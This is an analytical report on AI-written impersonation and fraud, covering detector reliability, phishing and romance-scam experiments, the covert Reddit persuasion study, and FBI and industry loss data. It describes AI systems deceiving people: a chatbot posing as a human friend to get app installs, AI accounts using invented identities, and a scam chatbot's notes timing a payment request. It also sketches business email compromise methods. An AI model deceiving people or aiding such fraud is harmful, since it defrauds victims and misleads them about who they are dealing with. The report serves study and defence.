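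A more common injustice today may be drawing the wrong conclusion from a correct flag. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues, 2026) tested Pangram and GPTZero on abstracts of academic articles. Neither flagged any of the 306 abstracts from 2013 to 2015. After a Gemini model improved the prose of each abstract, without access to the article, Pangram flagged 64% of them and GPTZero 38%. For abstracts from 2023 to 2025, the figures after polishing were 80% and 49%.

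The software correctly detected that a machine had shaped the wording, but the research and ideas belonged to the scientists. The prompt allowed more than grammar corrections, so lighter editing might trigger fewer flags. Non-native writers have more reason to ask for such help. In the latest year of applications that Isley and colleagues studied, GPTZero flagged at least one essay for 69% of international applicants and 39% of domestic ones. A detector with no bias in its errors can therefore still flag mostly people writing in a second language. The master's programme had banned AI, but most workplaces don't ban it for email.

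The choice of detector also affects who is suspected. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025), co-written by Pangram's two founders, compared Pangram with GPTZero on 1,000 articles. The two disagreed on 118, of which Pangram flagged 108 that GPTZero passed. Nobody knows how the journalists wrote these articles, so the comparison can't show which detector was right. The detectors agree on simpler material. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) reports that neither made a mistake on 200 human texts or on plain text from recent models. Partly edited writing may account for much of the disagreement, since Pangram also flagged the polished abstracts more often than GPTZero did.

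### Substack's scan button

The newsletter platform Substack gave these tools a large public trial. *Substack promotes human content with ‘scan for AI’ feature* (McPhee, 2026) reports that readers can scan any post published after 4.30pm on 21 July 2026. Pangram then estimates how much of the text a person wrote. The Next Web's *Substack adds AI detection to fight ‘Claudefishing’* adds that the text must be longer than 100 words and that only the reader who requested the scan sees the result. Substack's chief executive, Chris Best, objected to readers being misled about what they were reading, not to writers using AI.

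Substack writers can scan their drafts before publishing and add a statement on how they work. One writer used the statement to explain that English is not their first language and that they use AI as a copy editor. After early complaints, Substack let writers turn off scanning for a post without scanning it first. According to 404 Media's *Substackers Say New AI Detection Tool Is a ‘Witch Hunt’*, writers can also report and remove scans they believe are wrong, and a scan doesn't affect how easily readers find a post.

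Many writers still feared that one false result would ruin their reputation. Pangram's chief executive, Max Spero, told 404 Media that the company estimates its false positive rate at about one in 10,000. At that rate, a million human posts would produce 100 false flags. The admissions essays suggest a higher rate, about six in 10,000, if the 0.3% of applicants is divided evenly among five essays each. However, that test used an older version of Pangram.

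In *I Wouldn't Say Pangram is Broken*, the essayist deBoer (2026) reports that a reader told him the detector Pangram had flagged part of one of his old essays as 100% AI. He denied using AI and rescanned the passage of about 300 words, with the same result. But Pangram rated the whole essay of about 5,000 words 100% human, and it also rated smaller pieces of the passage as human.

Accusers can create this problem by choosing what to scan. An archive of 1,000 essays of that length contains more than 16,000 passages of 300 words, so even at one false positive in 10,000, a critic who scanned them all could expect to find one or two that Pangram wrongly flags. A low error rate for a random passage gives little protection to someone whose accuser has picked the passage. It isn't clear how deBoer's accuser chose the passage he scanned.

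Verdicts on the same text can also change over time. In *I'm Deleting Substack Because of AI*, Lizabeth (2026) recalls that a post she had written in a notes app was rated 67% AI, then 100% human months later. Nobody has verified her account, but such a change is possible whenever a company updates its detector. Anyone who uses a scan as evidence should at least record its date and the detector's version.

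The scan is of little use against impersonation because it only estimates how a post was written. An impostor who opened an account in a novelist's name could write every post without AI and get a perfect score.

### What a flag means for an email

A firm that wants to catch forged emails could run every incoming message through a detector. Suppose it receives 10,000 emails. All of the following figures are assumptions:

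- AI-written impersonations make up 100 of the emails, and the other 9,900 are genuine.
- The senders of 30% of the genuine emails, or 2,970, drafted them with AI.
- The detector catches 90% of the impersonations.
- It flags all the genuine emails drafted with AI and none of the others.

The detector flags 90 impersonations and 2,970 genuine emails, or 3,060 in total. Only 90/3,060, or 2.9%, of the flagged emails are impersonations.

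A flag raises the chance that an email is an impersonation from 1% to 2.9%. Forensic analysts would say it has a likelihood ratio of 3 (0.9/0.3). But someone would have to check 3,060 flagged emails to find 90 forgeries, which would take about 255 hours at five minutes each. The scans would cost only about $16 at Pangram's 2025 price for very short texts.

The result depends on the assumptions, so the table changes one of them at a time.

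| Change to the example | Emails flagged | Share that are impersonations |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3,060 | 2.9% |
| The detector catches every impersonation | 3,070 | 3.3% |
| The detector flags only half of the AI-drafted genuine emails | 1,575 | 5.7% |
| Senders draft only 10% of the genuine emails with AI | 1,080 | 8.3% |
| Only 10 of the 10,000 emails are impersonations | 3,006 | 0.3% |

The 30% figure for genuine email is a guess. Visokay and colleagues estimate that about 24% of web pages contained AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026, but people may write to colleagues quite differently. The calculation also assumes that the detector flags every AI-drafted email. That rate is probably too high, given that Pangram missed 20% to 36% of the polished abstracts and GPTZero missed more than half. The assumed 1% share of impersonations is probably also too high for most firms, and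 a lower share makes the result much worse.

Better software would hardly help. Even a detector that identified machine-written text perfectly would flag 3,070 emails, and nearly 97% of them would be genuine. As more honest people write with AI, machine authorship becomes weaker evidence of impersonation.

A flag would be much more informative if Martin never used AI. Suppose the detector wrongly flags 1% of the emails he types himself. As before, 1% of the emails in his name are forgeries by a model. Out of 10,000 emails, the detector would flag 90 forgeries and 99 genuine emails, so nearly half of the flags would be right. If Martin then began drafting 30% of his emails with a chatbot, the share of correct flags would fall back to about 3%. Ruth would have to know how often he uses a chatbot before she could interpret the result.

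## Trials that measure whether generated messages deceive people

A forged email causes a loss only if the recipient acts on it, however convincing it seems. Some researchers have therefore sent people generated messages and recorded whether the recipients clicked a link, answered a letter or installed an app.

Most of these trials tested personalisation, which means using facts about the recipient, such as their job. A message can be personalised without imitating the supposed sender's voice, and vice versa. None of the trials used messages that imitated the voice of someone the recipient knew.

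### Tailored emails

Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, recruited 101 people through university flyers and mailing lists, offering a $5 gift card or donation. They told the volunteers to expect targeted marketing emails, but not that the emails would be phishing or that the researchers would track clicks.

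The researchers then randomly divided the volunteers into four groups of about 25. One group received ordinary spam, which the researchers had edited until email providers stopped blocking it. Everyone in another group received the same email, written by human experts, which invited students of any subject to apply for research posts. For the other two groups, an AI tool searched the web for each person and wrote an individual email from what it found. In one of those groups, a researcher could correct the tool's work before the email went out.

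| Email | Clicked the link | Gave personalisation as a reason for trust |
|---|---|---|
| Edited spam | 12% | 0% |
| One email by human experts | 54% | about 20% |
| Individual emails by AI | 54% | about 40% |
| Individual emails by AI, checked by a person | 56% | about 40% |

The last column covers only volunteers who answered a follow-up question. Heiding and colleagues later published the trial in a journal as *Evaluating Large Language Models’ Ability to Automate Spear Phishing* (2026), with the same click rates.

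The emails came from invented people, such as a research coordinator or an academic at a well-known university, so the trial tested personalised emails sent under false identities. Recipients had no earlier emails from these senders to compare for style.

With 25 people in a group, a click rate of 54% is compatible with a true rate of about 35% to 72%, so the trial could have missed a large difference between AI and the experts in either direction. The gap between the spam and the other emails is too large to be chance, but the spam differed from them in subject and quality as well as personalisation.

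The experts' result is more surprising, because they sent the same text to everybody in their group and it did as well as emails that mentioned a person's own research. An offer of research work suits almost anyone at a university, so the choice of offer may have mattered more than the personal details. Many recipients of the AI emails said the details made them trust the message, but people aren't always good at explaining why they clicked.

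AI's clearer advantage was cost. The researchers took about 34 minutes to research and write one such email by hand, while the tool did it for about four cents. They also expect that sending everyone the same email would work less well on a larger and more varied group, whereas the tool could still write to each person separately.

### Older volunteers

For *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?*, Heiding and Lermen (2025) worked with Reuters journalists to test AI-written emails on 108 older volunteers from two Californian seniors' organisations. Each volunteer received one to three emails, 268 in all, and 12 people (11%) clicked a link. One email, sent in the name of an invented savings organisation, offered free coffee at a charity event. It greeted the recipient by name but was otherwise a template, so this trial mainly tested fluent text from a false sender.

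The 11% result shows that emails written by widely available chatbots can get some older people to click. It doesn't show that AI made the emails more effective, because nobody in the trial received an email written by a person. The rate is close to the one for edited spam in the earlier trial, but the emails and the recipients were too different for a proper comparison, so it doesn't show that older people are harder to fool than students. One of the 12, a retired physician of 85, had recently almost lost money in a real scam, but his bank declined the transaction.

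### Text messages on printed cards

*Assessing AI vs Human-Authored Spear Phishing SMS Attacks* (Francia, Hansen and colleagues, 2024) is a pilot study at Brigham Young University in which people could not tell AI-written phishing texts from human ones. It has since appeared in a journal. News sites reported the study in August 2026, and Paubox, a healthcare email company, presented it as a lesson for staff training.

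Twenty-five volunteers described their jobs, hobbies and home cities, and something they had recently posted online. GPT-4 used these details to write six text messages for each person. Students on a course about deception wrote six more, and reviewers rejected about a third of the students' work as unusable. The volunteers then ranked the twelve messages, printed on cards, by how likely they would be to click, and marked the point in the ranking after which they would not click.

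GPT-4's messages were above that point 28% of the time (42 of 150) and the students' 21.3% of the time (32 of 150). The confidence interval for the difference runs from 2.9 percentage points in the students' favour to 16.3 in GPT-4's, so the study doesn't establish which wrote more deceptive messages. The volunteers were right 52% of the time when guessing which messages were GPT-4's.

All twelve messages in the study were fake, and the volunteers guessed only who had written them, so the study did not test Paubox's conclusion that people cannot judge whether a message looks legitimate. Someone who is bad at recognising GPT-4's prose could still be good at recognising fraud. The volunteers put 72% of GPT-4's messages below the point where they would click.

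A message's topic made a clearer difference than its author. Messages about the recipient's job passed the click threshold 38% of the time, compared with 19% for hobbies and 17% for social media activity. Personal details could also backfire. One volunteer dismissed a message because it named a colleague who didn't exist, and another had given up the hobby mentioned in the message. A bank employee was impressed by a message that looked exactly like the fraud alerts at work, but it imitated an institution's format rather than a person's voice.

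### A week of conversation

The recipient of a single message has little time to develop trust or doubts. Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) studied longer conversations in *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, which examines romance-baiting, a fraud in which criminals befriend someone for weeks before steering them towards a fake investment. Each participant exchanged WhatsApp messages for seven days with two partners. Participants believed both partners were people, but one was an AI system built mainly on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Both partners worked from similar invented life stories and kept the conversation platonic.

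On the last day, each partner asked the participant to install a harmless app that stood in for a fraudulent investment platform. Participants complied with 46% of requests from the AI and 18% of those from human partners. They also reported trusting the AI more (p = 0.007; a difference this large would be unlikely if participants trusted both partners equally).

Only 22 people completed the study, so the compliance rates mean that about ten people followed the AI's recommendation and four followed the human's. If seven of them installed only the AI's app and one installed only the human's, a split at least that uneven would happen by chance about 7% of the time. The AI also recommended a productivity app while the human recommended a puzzle game, and some participants may have found the productivity app more useful.

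The human partners were university staff who had six hours' training and took part as one of their work duties. Gressel and colleagues note that real scammers have months of practice and, often, captors who punish failure. The AI may have outperformed the staff partly by being more attentive. Participants sent it 70% to 80% of their messages, and one called it a very good listener. When it forgot a participant's name or introduced itself twice, participants accepted a simple excuse.

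After the researchers revealed that one partner was an AI, 20 of the 22 participants correctly identified it. Gressel and colleagues attribute this to hindsight bias, the tendency to see an outcome as obvious once it is known. That may explain the participants' confidence but not their accuracy, since guessing would have produced about 11 correct answers. The messages apparently contained evidence that participants had explained away. This fits Zhu and Molnar's finding that readers rarely consider AI unless somebody mentions it.

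The experiment tested a false identity maintained through fluent, attentive conversation, but not whether an AI could impersonate a friend whose writing style the participant already knew.

### Letters from constituents who did not exist

In 2020, the political scientists Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner sent 32,398 emails to about 7,200 American state legislators, an experiment they describe in Brookings' *How generative AI impacts democratic engagement*. Students wrote some of the letters, arguing from the left or the right on six issues, and GPT-3 wrote the rest using the students' letters as examples. The researchers treated a reply as a sign that the legislator's office found the letter credible.

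Offices answered the AI letters about 2 percentage points less often than the students' letters. The rates were nearly identical for gun control and health, and the AI letters did slightly better on education, though the difference was not statistically significant. They were answered about 4 points less often on policing, reproductive rights and taxes. With so many emails, even a 2-point gap is probably not chance, so some offices must have noticed a difference. One legislator spotted a letter from a "Rebecca Johnson" who described herself as a single father. Current models would presumably make fewer mistakes like that.

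The students also wrote under invented names, so the experiment compared machine-written forgeries with human ones. It tested fluent text and made no attempt to imitate a real constituent. It also can't show that the letters influenced anybody, because an office may answer routine mail without the legislator reading it, and a polite reply doesn't mean that a vote has changed. A real campaign would depend more on an official counting the letters, as the later cases of forged public comments illustrate.

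### Personalisation and style on Reddit

An experiment by researchers at the University of Zurich came closer to separating personalisation from style. They used r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion, invite others to argue against it, and award a "delta" to replies that change their mind. Between November 2024 and March 2025, the researchers posted replies there without telling anyone that AI had written them.

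Their draft, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), describes three kinds of reply, which they assigned to posts at random.

| Reply | What the model had | Earned a delta | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generic | The post | 17% | 12–23% |
| Personalised | The post, and guesses at the poster's age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics | 18% | 13–25% |
| Community style | The post, and fine-tuning on earlier replies that had earned deltas | 9% | 5–14% |
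| Human users' replies | Not applicable | 3% | 2–3% |

Information about the poster raised the success rate by only about one percentage point, which could easily be chance. Writing in the forum's own style seems to have made the replies less persuasive, but this may be due to the model and not the style. GPT-4o wrote all of these replies, while a mixture of GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B wrote the other two kinds. A forum's shared style is also very different from the voice of one person the reader knows.

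The comparison with human users is biased in the AI's favor. Another model chose each AI reply from 16 drafts, while the human figure includes everyone who replied directly to a post, however casually. The researchers also excluded more than half of the 1,061 posts they had answered because the posts had since been deleted, leaving 478.

Some of the accounts posed as people with particular histories. According to the forum's moderators, these included a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a black man who opposed Black Lives Matter. All were invented, so nobody's name or voice was stolen. The draft doesn't compare replies with and without such a history, so it is unclear how much the false identities contributed to the result.

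To isolate the effect of voice, a trial would have to send everyone the same request in the name of someone they know, but imitate that person's style in only half of the messages. Researchers could also add a fact that only a colleague should know to half of the messages in each group, to compare the two effects. This would take many more people than most of these trials had. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the click rate from 54% to 64%, researchers would need about 375 people in each group. They would also have to impersonate real colleagues, and the reaction to the Zurich experiment suggests that they would need to take great care in obtaining consent.

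### Objections to the Reddit experiment

The forum bans AI-written comments, and its users had not agreed to take part in research. When the moderators disclosed the experiment in April 2025, the information scientist Casey Fiesler called it "one of the worst violations of research ethics I've ever seen". Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) also quotes Sara Gilbert, research director of a Cornell lab that studies online communities. She argued that the experiment had damaged the forum because its members could no longer trust that they were debating people.

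The researchers apologised for breaking the rules but defended the experiment. They said telling users about the AI would have made the study impossible, they had checked every comment for harm, and the subject was important enough to justify it. The first argument is correct for the design they used, since people who know they are talking to a machine can't show whether they would have been deceived. But it doesn't explain why the researchers couldn't have approached the moderators beforehand. The moderators said they often help researchers who ask.

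The personalised replies raised a further objection because the researchers had a model infer personal characteristics from people's posting histories. Pursuit's *We can’t tell if we’re being persuaded by a person* reports that the university's ethics board had originally approved arguments based on values, but the project then went further. According to 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*, the instructions to the profiling model falsely stated that the users had given informed consent.

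According to the moderators, the university first responded that the project had yielded important insights and carried minimal risks, so blocking publication would be disproportionate. It had given the lead researcher a formal warning. After the story spread, a spokesperson told 404 Media that the ethics committee had called the study "exceptionally challenging". The committee had advised the researchers to justify their approach better, inform participants as far as possible and follow the platform's rules, but its advice was not legally binding. The university promised an investigation and stricter reviews, and the researchers decided not to publish. Reddit banned the accounts and said it was preparing legal demands.

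### From clicks to losses

Even when researchers do obtain consent, volunteers may not behave like victims. The people in the 2024 phishing trial had signed up for a study, stated their field of work and agreed to receive targeted marketing emails. Some may have clicked on a research offer because they assumed it came from the study. Heiding and Lermen suspect the opposite bias in their trial, because older volunteers who knew they were in a study of emails, and received several within days, may have been unusually careful. Both explanations are plausible, so click rates among volunteers could be too high or too low.

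Unread email adds to the uncertainty. In the 2024 trial, only 60 of the 101 volunteers either claimed their reward within a week or clicked a phishing link. Heiding and colleagues suggest that the others may not have checked their email, which would make the real success rate higher. But dividing the clicks by 60 would exaggerate the rate, because the 60 include everyone who clicked but leave out some people who read the email and ignored it.

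Comparisons between randomly assigned groups are more trustworthy than the rates themselves, because volunteers in every group have the same reasons to be careless or cautious. An organisation can avoid relying on volunteers by testing its own members. Czybik, Kouam and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, did this with 7,700 participants in a university's security training. *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026) had people rate how suspicious emails seemed instead of measuring real clicks, because sending personalised attacks to real targets raises serious ethical concerns. However, such ratings are even weaker evidence about losses than clicks are.

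After clicking, a victim still has to enter a password or send money before losing anything, and a bank or a colleague may stop the payment. A large difference in clicks can also lead to a smaller difference in payments. Herley argues that the few people who respond to an implausible message are more likely to pay. Suppose that 2% of those who click a tailored email go on to pay, compared with 6% of those who click obvious spam. At the click rates of 54% and 12%, 1,000 emails of each kind would produce about 11 and 7 payments. The tailored emails would get 4.5 times as many clicks but only 1.5 times as many payments.

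The romance-baiting study asked participants to install an app, which is closer to what a scammer wants than a click, but installing it cost nothing. Insiders whom Gressel and colleagues interviewed said that in real operations, senior staff take over when it is time to extract money. The study also required participants to spend at least 15 minutes a day with each partner, while real targets can stop replying at any time.

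Persuasion can work much better when people are required to pay attention. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Kalla (2026) gave some of 3,160 participants a chatbot that quietly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. After eight weeks, their attitudes had moved by 0.034 standard deviations. A single conversation in which the chatbot argued openly moved attitudes by 0.36, about ten times as much. This chatbot hid its purpose but not its identity, and changing a political view is different from approving a payment. Still, a scam conversation that a researcher arranges could likewise be much more persuasive than one that a stranger has to start.

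In a related experiment, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, found that AI raised nearly three times as much in real donations to Save the Children as professional canvassers did. The charity was genuine, so this was persuasion rather than impersonation, but the result suggests that AI can get people to pay as well as click or chat. In the same series of experiments, coached human experts could match the AI once it had to write at human speed and length, which suggests that much of its advantage came from supplying more information.

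Ruth's case differs from all of these trials. The forger asks her to do something she does every week, for someone she already trusts, so the email needs no link and the forger doesn't have to befriend her over a long period. Whether the request succeeds may depend as much on a firm's payment rules as on the email's wording. Only records of actual fraud can show how often such requests succeed and how much money victims lose.

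## What is known about fraud in practice

According to the FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), victims of business email compromise reported losing $3.05 billion in 2025, or about $123,000 per complaint. Only 135 of the 24,768 complaints mentioned AI. Yet researchers who ran detectors on malicious emails estimated that language models were writing 14% of business email compromise attacks by April 2025. Much of the gap arises because the FBI relies on reports from victims, who may never learn how the email was written. Email security companies can examine the text but seldom find out whether anyone paid.

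### The scheme and what a model adds

Business email compromise depends on knowing who can release money and whose requests that person acts on. The criminal writes in the name of a manager or supplier, from a lookalike address or from the real mailbox if he has broken into it. He gives a pretext for the payment, such as an overdue invoice or new bank details. The money goes to an account that he or an accomplice controls, and he has to move it on before the firm notices.

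Access to a real mailbox can help a fraudster more than good prose. SecurityWeek's *Microsoft Disrupts Large-Scale BEC Campaign* describes attackers who stole email passwords through a fake sign-in page, then set the mailboxes to forward any message that mentioned invoices or payments. The most persuasive detail in the forged email to Ruth was the Leeds unit. Someone reading Martin's mail would know that the firm was about to pay a deposit there, which a chatbot couldn't guess.

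A model can correct the criminal's English, adapt the message to each firm, invent correspondence to support the request, and produce many versions. In the university trial by Czybik and colleagues, tailored emails got almost three times as many clicks as generic phishing, whether a person or a model had written the generic version. So tailoring probably matters more than fluency, at least where the human-written emails are already competent. Even with a convincing email, the criminal still needs a bank account to receive the money.

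Most criminals don't seem to put much effort into their messages. Microsoft counted about 10.7 million business email compromise attacks in the first quarter of 2026 and described them as largely generic and low-effort. In the second quarter, one automated campaign reached more than 67,000 users at 42,000 organisations in under three hours (Microsoft, 2026). It averaged fewer than two recipients per organisation, so the sender had probably picked them by their jobs.

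### A million emails from the chief executive

Microsoft (2026) described a more elaborate campaign in September. Between 3 and 5 August, somebody sent more than a million emails, 87.7% of them to users in the United States. The sender posed as the chief executive or another senior officer of the recipient's company and asked the accounts department to pay an invoice of nearly $50,000.

The message was a brief approval of the "invoice below". A detailed bill for an annual subscription to ServiceNow, a business software company, followed the executive's signature. Its billing section named the recipient's company and executive. In a short exchange below the bill, the executive and ServiceNow's president appeared to discuss the purchase. All of it was fake, and Microsoft found no evidence that anyone had broken into ServiceNow or the other companies named. The sender had registered a lookalike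 ServiceNow web address on 31 July, three days before sending the emails.

The invented exchange helped make the purchase seem legitimate, as a familiar voice would in a smaller firm. Even to a clerk who didn't know how the chief executive writes, the purchase appeared to have a history. The executive's own message was so short that it had hardly any style to imitate.

The forgery also had visible flaws. Some subject lines misspelled "payment" as "Parment", and the forwarded messages lacked the date lines that email programs normally add. In the exchange, the executive asked ServiceNow to send the invoice directly to the accounts department, but the invoice came from the executive instead.

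Microsoft inferred mainly from the layout code that the sender had used AI. The code contained long explanatory comments, labelled sections and banners of equals signs, and the templates were highly uniform. Microsoft also mentioned the use of em dashes. It said these signs suggest that generative AI was involved but don't establish how much of the content AI produced.

That caution seems right. The comments are fairly good evidence that someone built the template with a chatbot, although human programmers write comments too, and an honest company's newsletter could contain the same ones. The em dash is much weaker evidence, since plenty of people use it. Neither shows that a model wrote the invented exchange. The invoice numbers and the story stayed largely the same from one company to the next. The names changed, but ordinary mail-merge software can fill those in. The scammers may have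 used AI only to make a single well-made template, and commercial email services to send it in bulk.

Smalley (2026), in *Microsoft sees some new wrinkles in invoice-scam emails*, presents the campaign as a sign that criminals increasingly use AI, but also repeats Microsoft's caveat. Mimecast, another email security company, has described a different sender's campaign, which also paired automated fake email threads with an executive's invented approval.

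Microsoft gave no figure for payments. If one recipient in 100,000 had paid, the sender would have collected about ten payments, or nearly $500,000. A campaign like this could be profitable even if almost everyone recognized the fraud, so its size is weak evidence of how convincing it was.

### What the FBI's $893 million includes

The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center received just over a million complaints in 2025, with total reported losses of $20.877 billion. Its annual report for that year was the first to give figures for AI, with 22,364 complaints and $893 million in losses (KTVU, *FBI report adds AI-enabled scams for the first time*, 2026). That is 2.2% of all complaints and 4.3% of all reported losses.

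| Type of crime | All reported losses | Losses in AI-related complaints | AI-related share of losses | AI-related complaints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All types | $20.88 billion | $893 million | 4.3% | 22,364 |
| Investment fraud | $8.65 billion | $632 million | 7.3% | 4,356 |
| Business email compromise | $3.05 billion | $30 million | 1.0% | 135 |
| Tech support fraud | $2.13 billion | $19 million | 0.9% | 574 |
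| Romance and confidence fraud | $929 million | $19 million | 2.0% | 626 |

The FBI gives each complaint one crime type and can then add descriptors. The descriptor "AI Related" means that the information reported refers to artificial intelligence. The full loss from any complaint with that descriptor counts toward the $893 million, even if AI played a small part in the fraud. A fake investment in an AI company might therefore count although the criminals used no AI. FBI analysts review complaints "as appropriate", which may remove some of these cases.

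Victims probably also often fail to report that AI was used. Someone who paid a forged invoice usually can't tell whether a chatbot wrote it, and the FBI says that many victims don't realise how far AI may be involved.

The total also covers much more than writing. The FBI's examples include cloned voices that ask for wire payments, and videos that appear to show celebrities recommending an investment. Victims reported losing more than $5 million to "distress" scams, in which criminals imitate the voice of a relative in trouble. Investment fraud makes up 71% of the AI-related total. The FBI doesn't separate text from voice and video, so its data can't give a figure for written impersonation alone. The closest category is business email compromise, at $30 million, but that may include cloned voices. The breakdown by crime accounts for only about $799 million of the $893 million, so the true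 total for each category could be somewhat higher.

Losses in the 135 business complaints averaged about $224,000, compared with $123,000 for business email compromise in general. The difference doesn't show that AI makes the fraud more lucrative, because a few very large losses could produce the higher average, and a firm that has lost a lot of money is more likely to investigate how it happened.

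Not everyone who loses money to fraud tells the FBI. beSpacific's *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026) summarises the Consumer Federation of America's attempt to account for unreported losses. The Federation estimated that online scams and crimes cost $148.2 billion and AI-enabled fraud $6.3 billion. Both figures are about seven times the FBI's, so the AI estimate looks like the FBI's $893 million scaled up. If so, it has the same problems of definition.

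### Estimates of how much malicious email AI writes

The best-documented estimate of how much spam is AI-generated comes from a study of emails that the security company Barracuda collected between February 2022 and April 2025. According to Barracuda's *Half the spam in your inbox is generated by AI* (2025), researchers from Columbia University and the University of Chicago trained detectors to identify AI-generated emails. They assumed that people had written the emails sent before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, so they could use those emails to measure how often a detector wrongly flagged human writing.

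An analyst who knows the error rates can estimate the share of machine-written emails without being right about each one:

share = (f − a) / (c − a)

Here f is the share of recent emails that the detector flags, a is its false positive rate, and c is the share of machine-written emails that it catches. With invented figures of f = 22%, a = 2% and c = 80%, the estimate is (0.22 − 0.02)/(0.80 − 0.02), or about 26%. The estimate would be too high if changes in human writing since 2022 triggered more false positives, and too low if the detector caught less than 80% of machine-written emails.

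Researchers attributed 51% of spam and 14% of business email compromise to AI by April 2025. The figure for business email compromise may be lower partly because requests for payment can be very short, and detectors miss more AI-written text when it is short. Criminals who write to a few chosen executives also have less need for AI than those who send millions of advertisements.

Other companies' estimates vary much more. Hoxhunt's *Phishing Trends Report* draws on phishing emails reported to the company, which trains staff to recognise them. Security Magazine's *82% of all phishing emails utilized AI* covers an analysis by KnowBe4, another training company. KnowBe4 (2026) has since published a higher figure.

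| Source | What was counted | Period | Share attributed to AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barracuda | Spam | April 2025 | 51% |
| Barracuda | Business email compromise | April 2025 | 14% |
| Hoxhunt | Reported phishing | Most of 2025 | 1–4% |
| Hoxhunt | Reported phishing | December 2025 | 56% |
| Hoxhunt | Reported phishing | January 2026 | 40% |
| Security Magazine | Phishing with "some use of AI" | September 2024 to February 2025 | 82.6% |
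| KnowBe4 | "AI driven" phishing | Report of April 2026 | 86% |

For early 2025, KnowBe4's figure is at least about twenty times Hoxhunt's, so the companies are almost certainly measuring different things. "Some use of AI" is a loose category that might include an email in which AI produced only a picture or the layout. According to SC Media's *AI phishing, malicious SVGs continues after surge over holidays* (2026), Hoxhunt's signs of AI included descriptive comments in an email's code, the same clue that Microsoft relied on. A plain-text email has no such code, so Hoxhunt could miss one written entirely by a model. A few large campaigns built on one template could also explain much of the jump in December, since criminals as a whole are unlikely to have changed their habits within a month.

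A rising share doesn't necessarily mean more fraud. The Anti-Phishing Working Group (APWG), an industry coalition, counted 3.8 million phishing attacks in 2025, up only 1% from 3.76 million in 2024. But APWG counts fraudulent websites, and a criminal can send any number of emails that lead to one site. Its *Phishing Activity Trends Report, 2nd Quarter 2026* records a much sharper rise in business email compromise. Attempts to obtain a wire transfer increased by 88% in one quarter, and the average amount requested rose by 45% to $61,732. We can't tell from these figures whether AI caused the increase.

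*Read This Paper to Get $50 Million* (2026), a study of text-message scams that people had posted on Reddit, found a sharp rise between 2022 and 2023 in scams that try to start a conversation. ChatGPT spread in those years, but so did ready-made phishing kits, so the timing is weak evidence that AI caused the rise. The study doesn't estimate AI's part in it because the researchers couldn't distinguish human text from generated text.

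### From machine-written emails to losses

These sources give little basis for estimating losses from AI-written fraud. If AI-written emails accounted for 14% of business email compromise losses in 2025, their share would be about $427 million, or 14 times the $30 million in complaints that mention AI. But the 14% comes from emails that Barracuda examined, including many that nobody fell for, and AI-written attempts may succeed more or less often than others. Even $427 million wouldn't measure the damage caused by AI, because many of the same criminals would otherwise have written the emails themselves.

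OpenAI and Anthropic can see a criminal's requests to their chatbots, which the FBI and email companies cannot. Both companies publish reports on accounts they have banned for misuse. These reports can document what people tried to do, but the companies usually can't tell whether anyone received the message or lost money. They may also fail to recognise a fraudulent request, since a fraudster and an honest clerk could both ask for a polite reminder about an unpaid invoice. They can't see requests at all when a criminal runs an open-weight model on his own computer. Counts of banned accounts are therefore a poor guide to how common AI-written fraud is.

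Investigators would learn more from linking these records than from improving any one of them. If banks recorded which email led to each fraudulent payment, and investigators had a way to identify the machine-written emails, they could compare the losses from machine-written and human-written messages.

### A false David Epstein

Individual cases show more clearly how a scammer uses a model over a whole conversation. On 6 October 2026, the psychologist Russ Poldrack received an email in the name of David Epstein, a best-selling non-fiction author, praising a book Poldrack had written. Poldrack (2026), in *Digging into an AI-enabled author scam*, recalls that the greeting "Hi, Poldrack" seemed odd but the rest made sense. He replied in earnest, in case the email was real.

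Each further email flattered him, answered his points and ended with another question. By the third, Poldrack thought the writing sounded very much like AI, and he contacted Epstein's office. The office confirmed Epstein hadn't sent the emails and said many other authors had received similar ones. Poldrack kept replying to find out what the scam was. After four emails, the sender still hadn't asked him for anything.

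Poldrack also had Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, examine the conversation. Its analysis listed several signs:

- The greeting used his surname, as if a template had filled in the wrong field.
- The first email praised the book in terms that could have come from its back cover, with no mention of a particular chapter or example.
- The replies took up his points one by one in the same order, then asked a single open question.
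- Nothing in the emails referred to Epstein's own books or current work.
- The sender used a free Gmail account, not an address at Epstein's own website.

The repetitive structure suggests that a model wrote the emails, but the real Epstein could have used a chatbot too. The free Gmail account and the lack of anything personal are better evidence that the sender wasn't Epstein, although many real authors use Gmail. Claude's analysis also included a warning that none of this was proof, and asking Epstein's office settled the matter.

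The sender doesn't seem to have tried to imitate Epstein's voice. A model could have learned it from Epstein's several books, and Poldrack, an experienced author, might have noticed a good imitation. But Poldrack had no earlier emails from Epstein to compare with this one, and a famous name and well-chosen praise were enough to get a reply.

### Scammers who sent the wrong text

Victoria Strauss runs Writer Beware, a site that warns authors about fraud. Her *How Those Personalized Generative AI Scam Emails Are Built* (2026) examines two emails in which scammers accidentally exposed their methods.

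One message, dated 22 September 2026, used the name of Rakia Clark, a real editor at HarperCollins. The sender had forgotten to complete the template, so square brackets still marked the places for the book's themes, characters and genre. The sentence introducing the sender also ran Clark's name together with the publisher's. If the sender had filled in the gaps, the message would have looked like an editor's personal response to the author's novel.

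In the other email, the scammer had pasted a chatbot's working notes along with its proposed reply. In the notes, the chatbot classed the author as "Warm / Cooperatively Engaged", placed the conversation in its third phase, and explained why it was too early to include a payment link. Strauss says that authors who show her such messages are often confused because the first ones don't mention fees. The scammers deliberately wait to ask for money until they have built trust over a long exchange.

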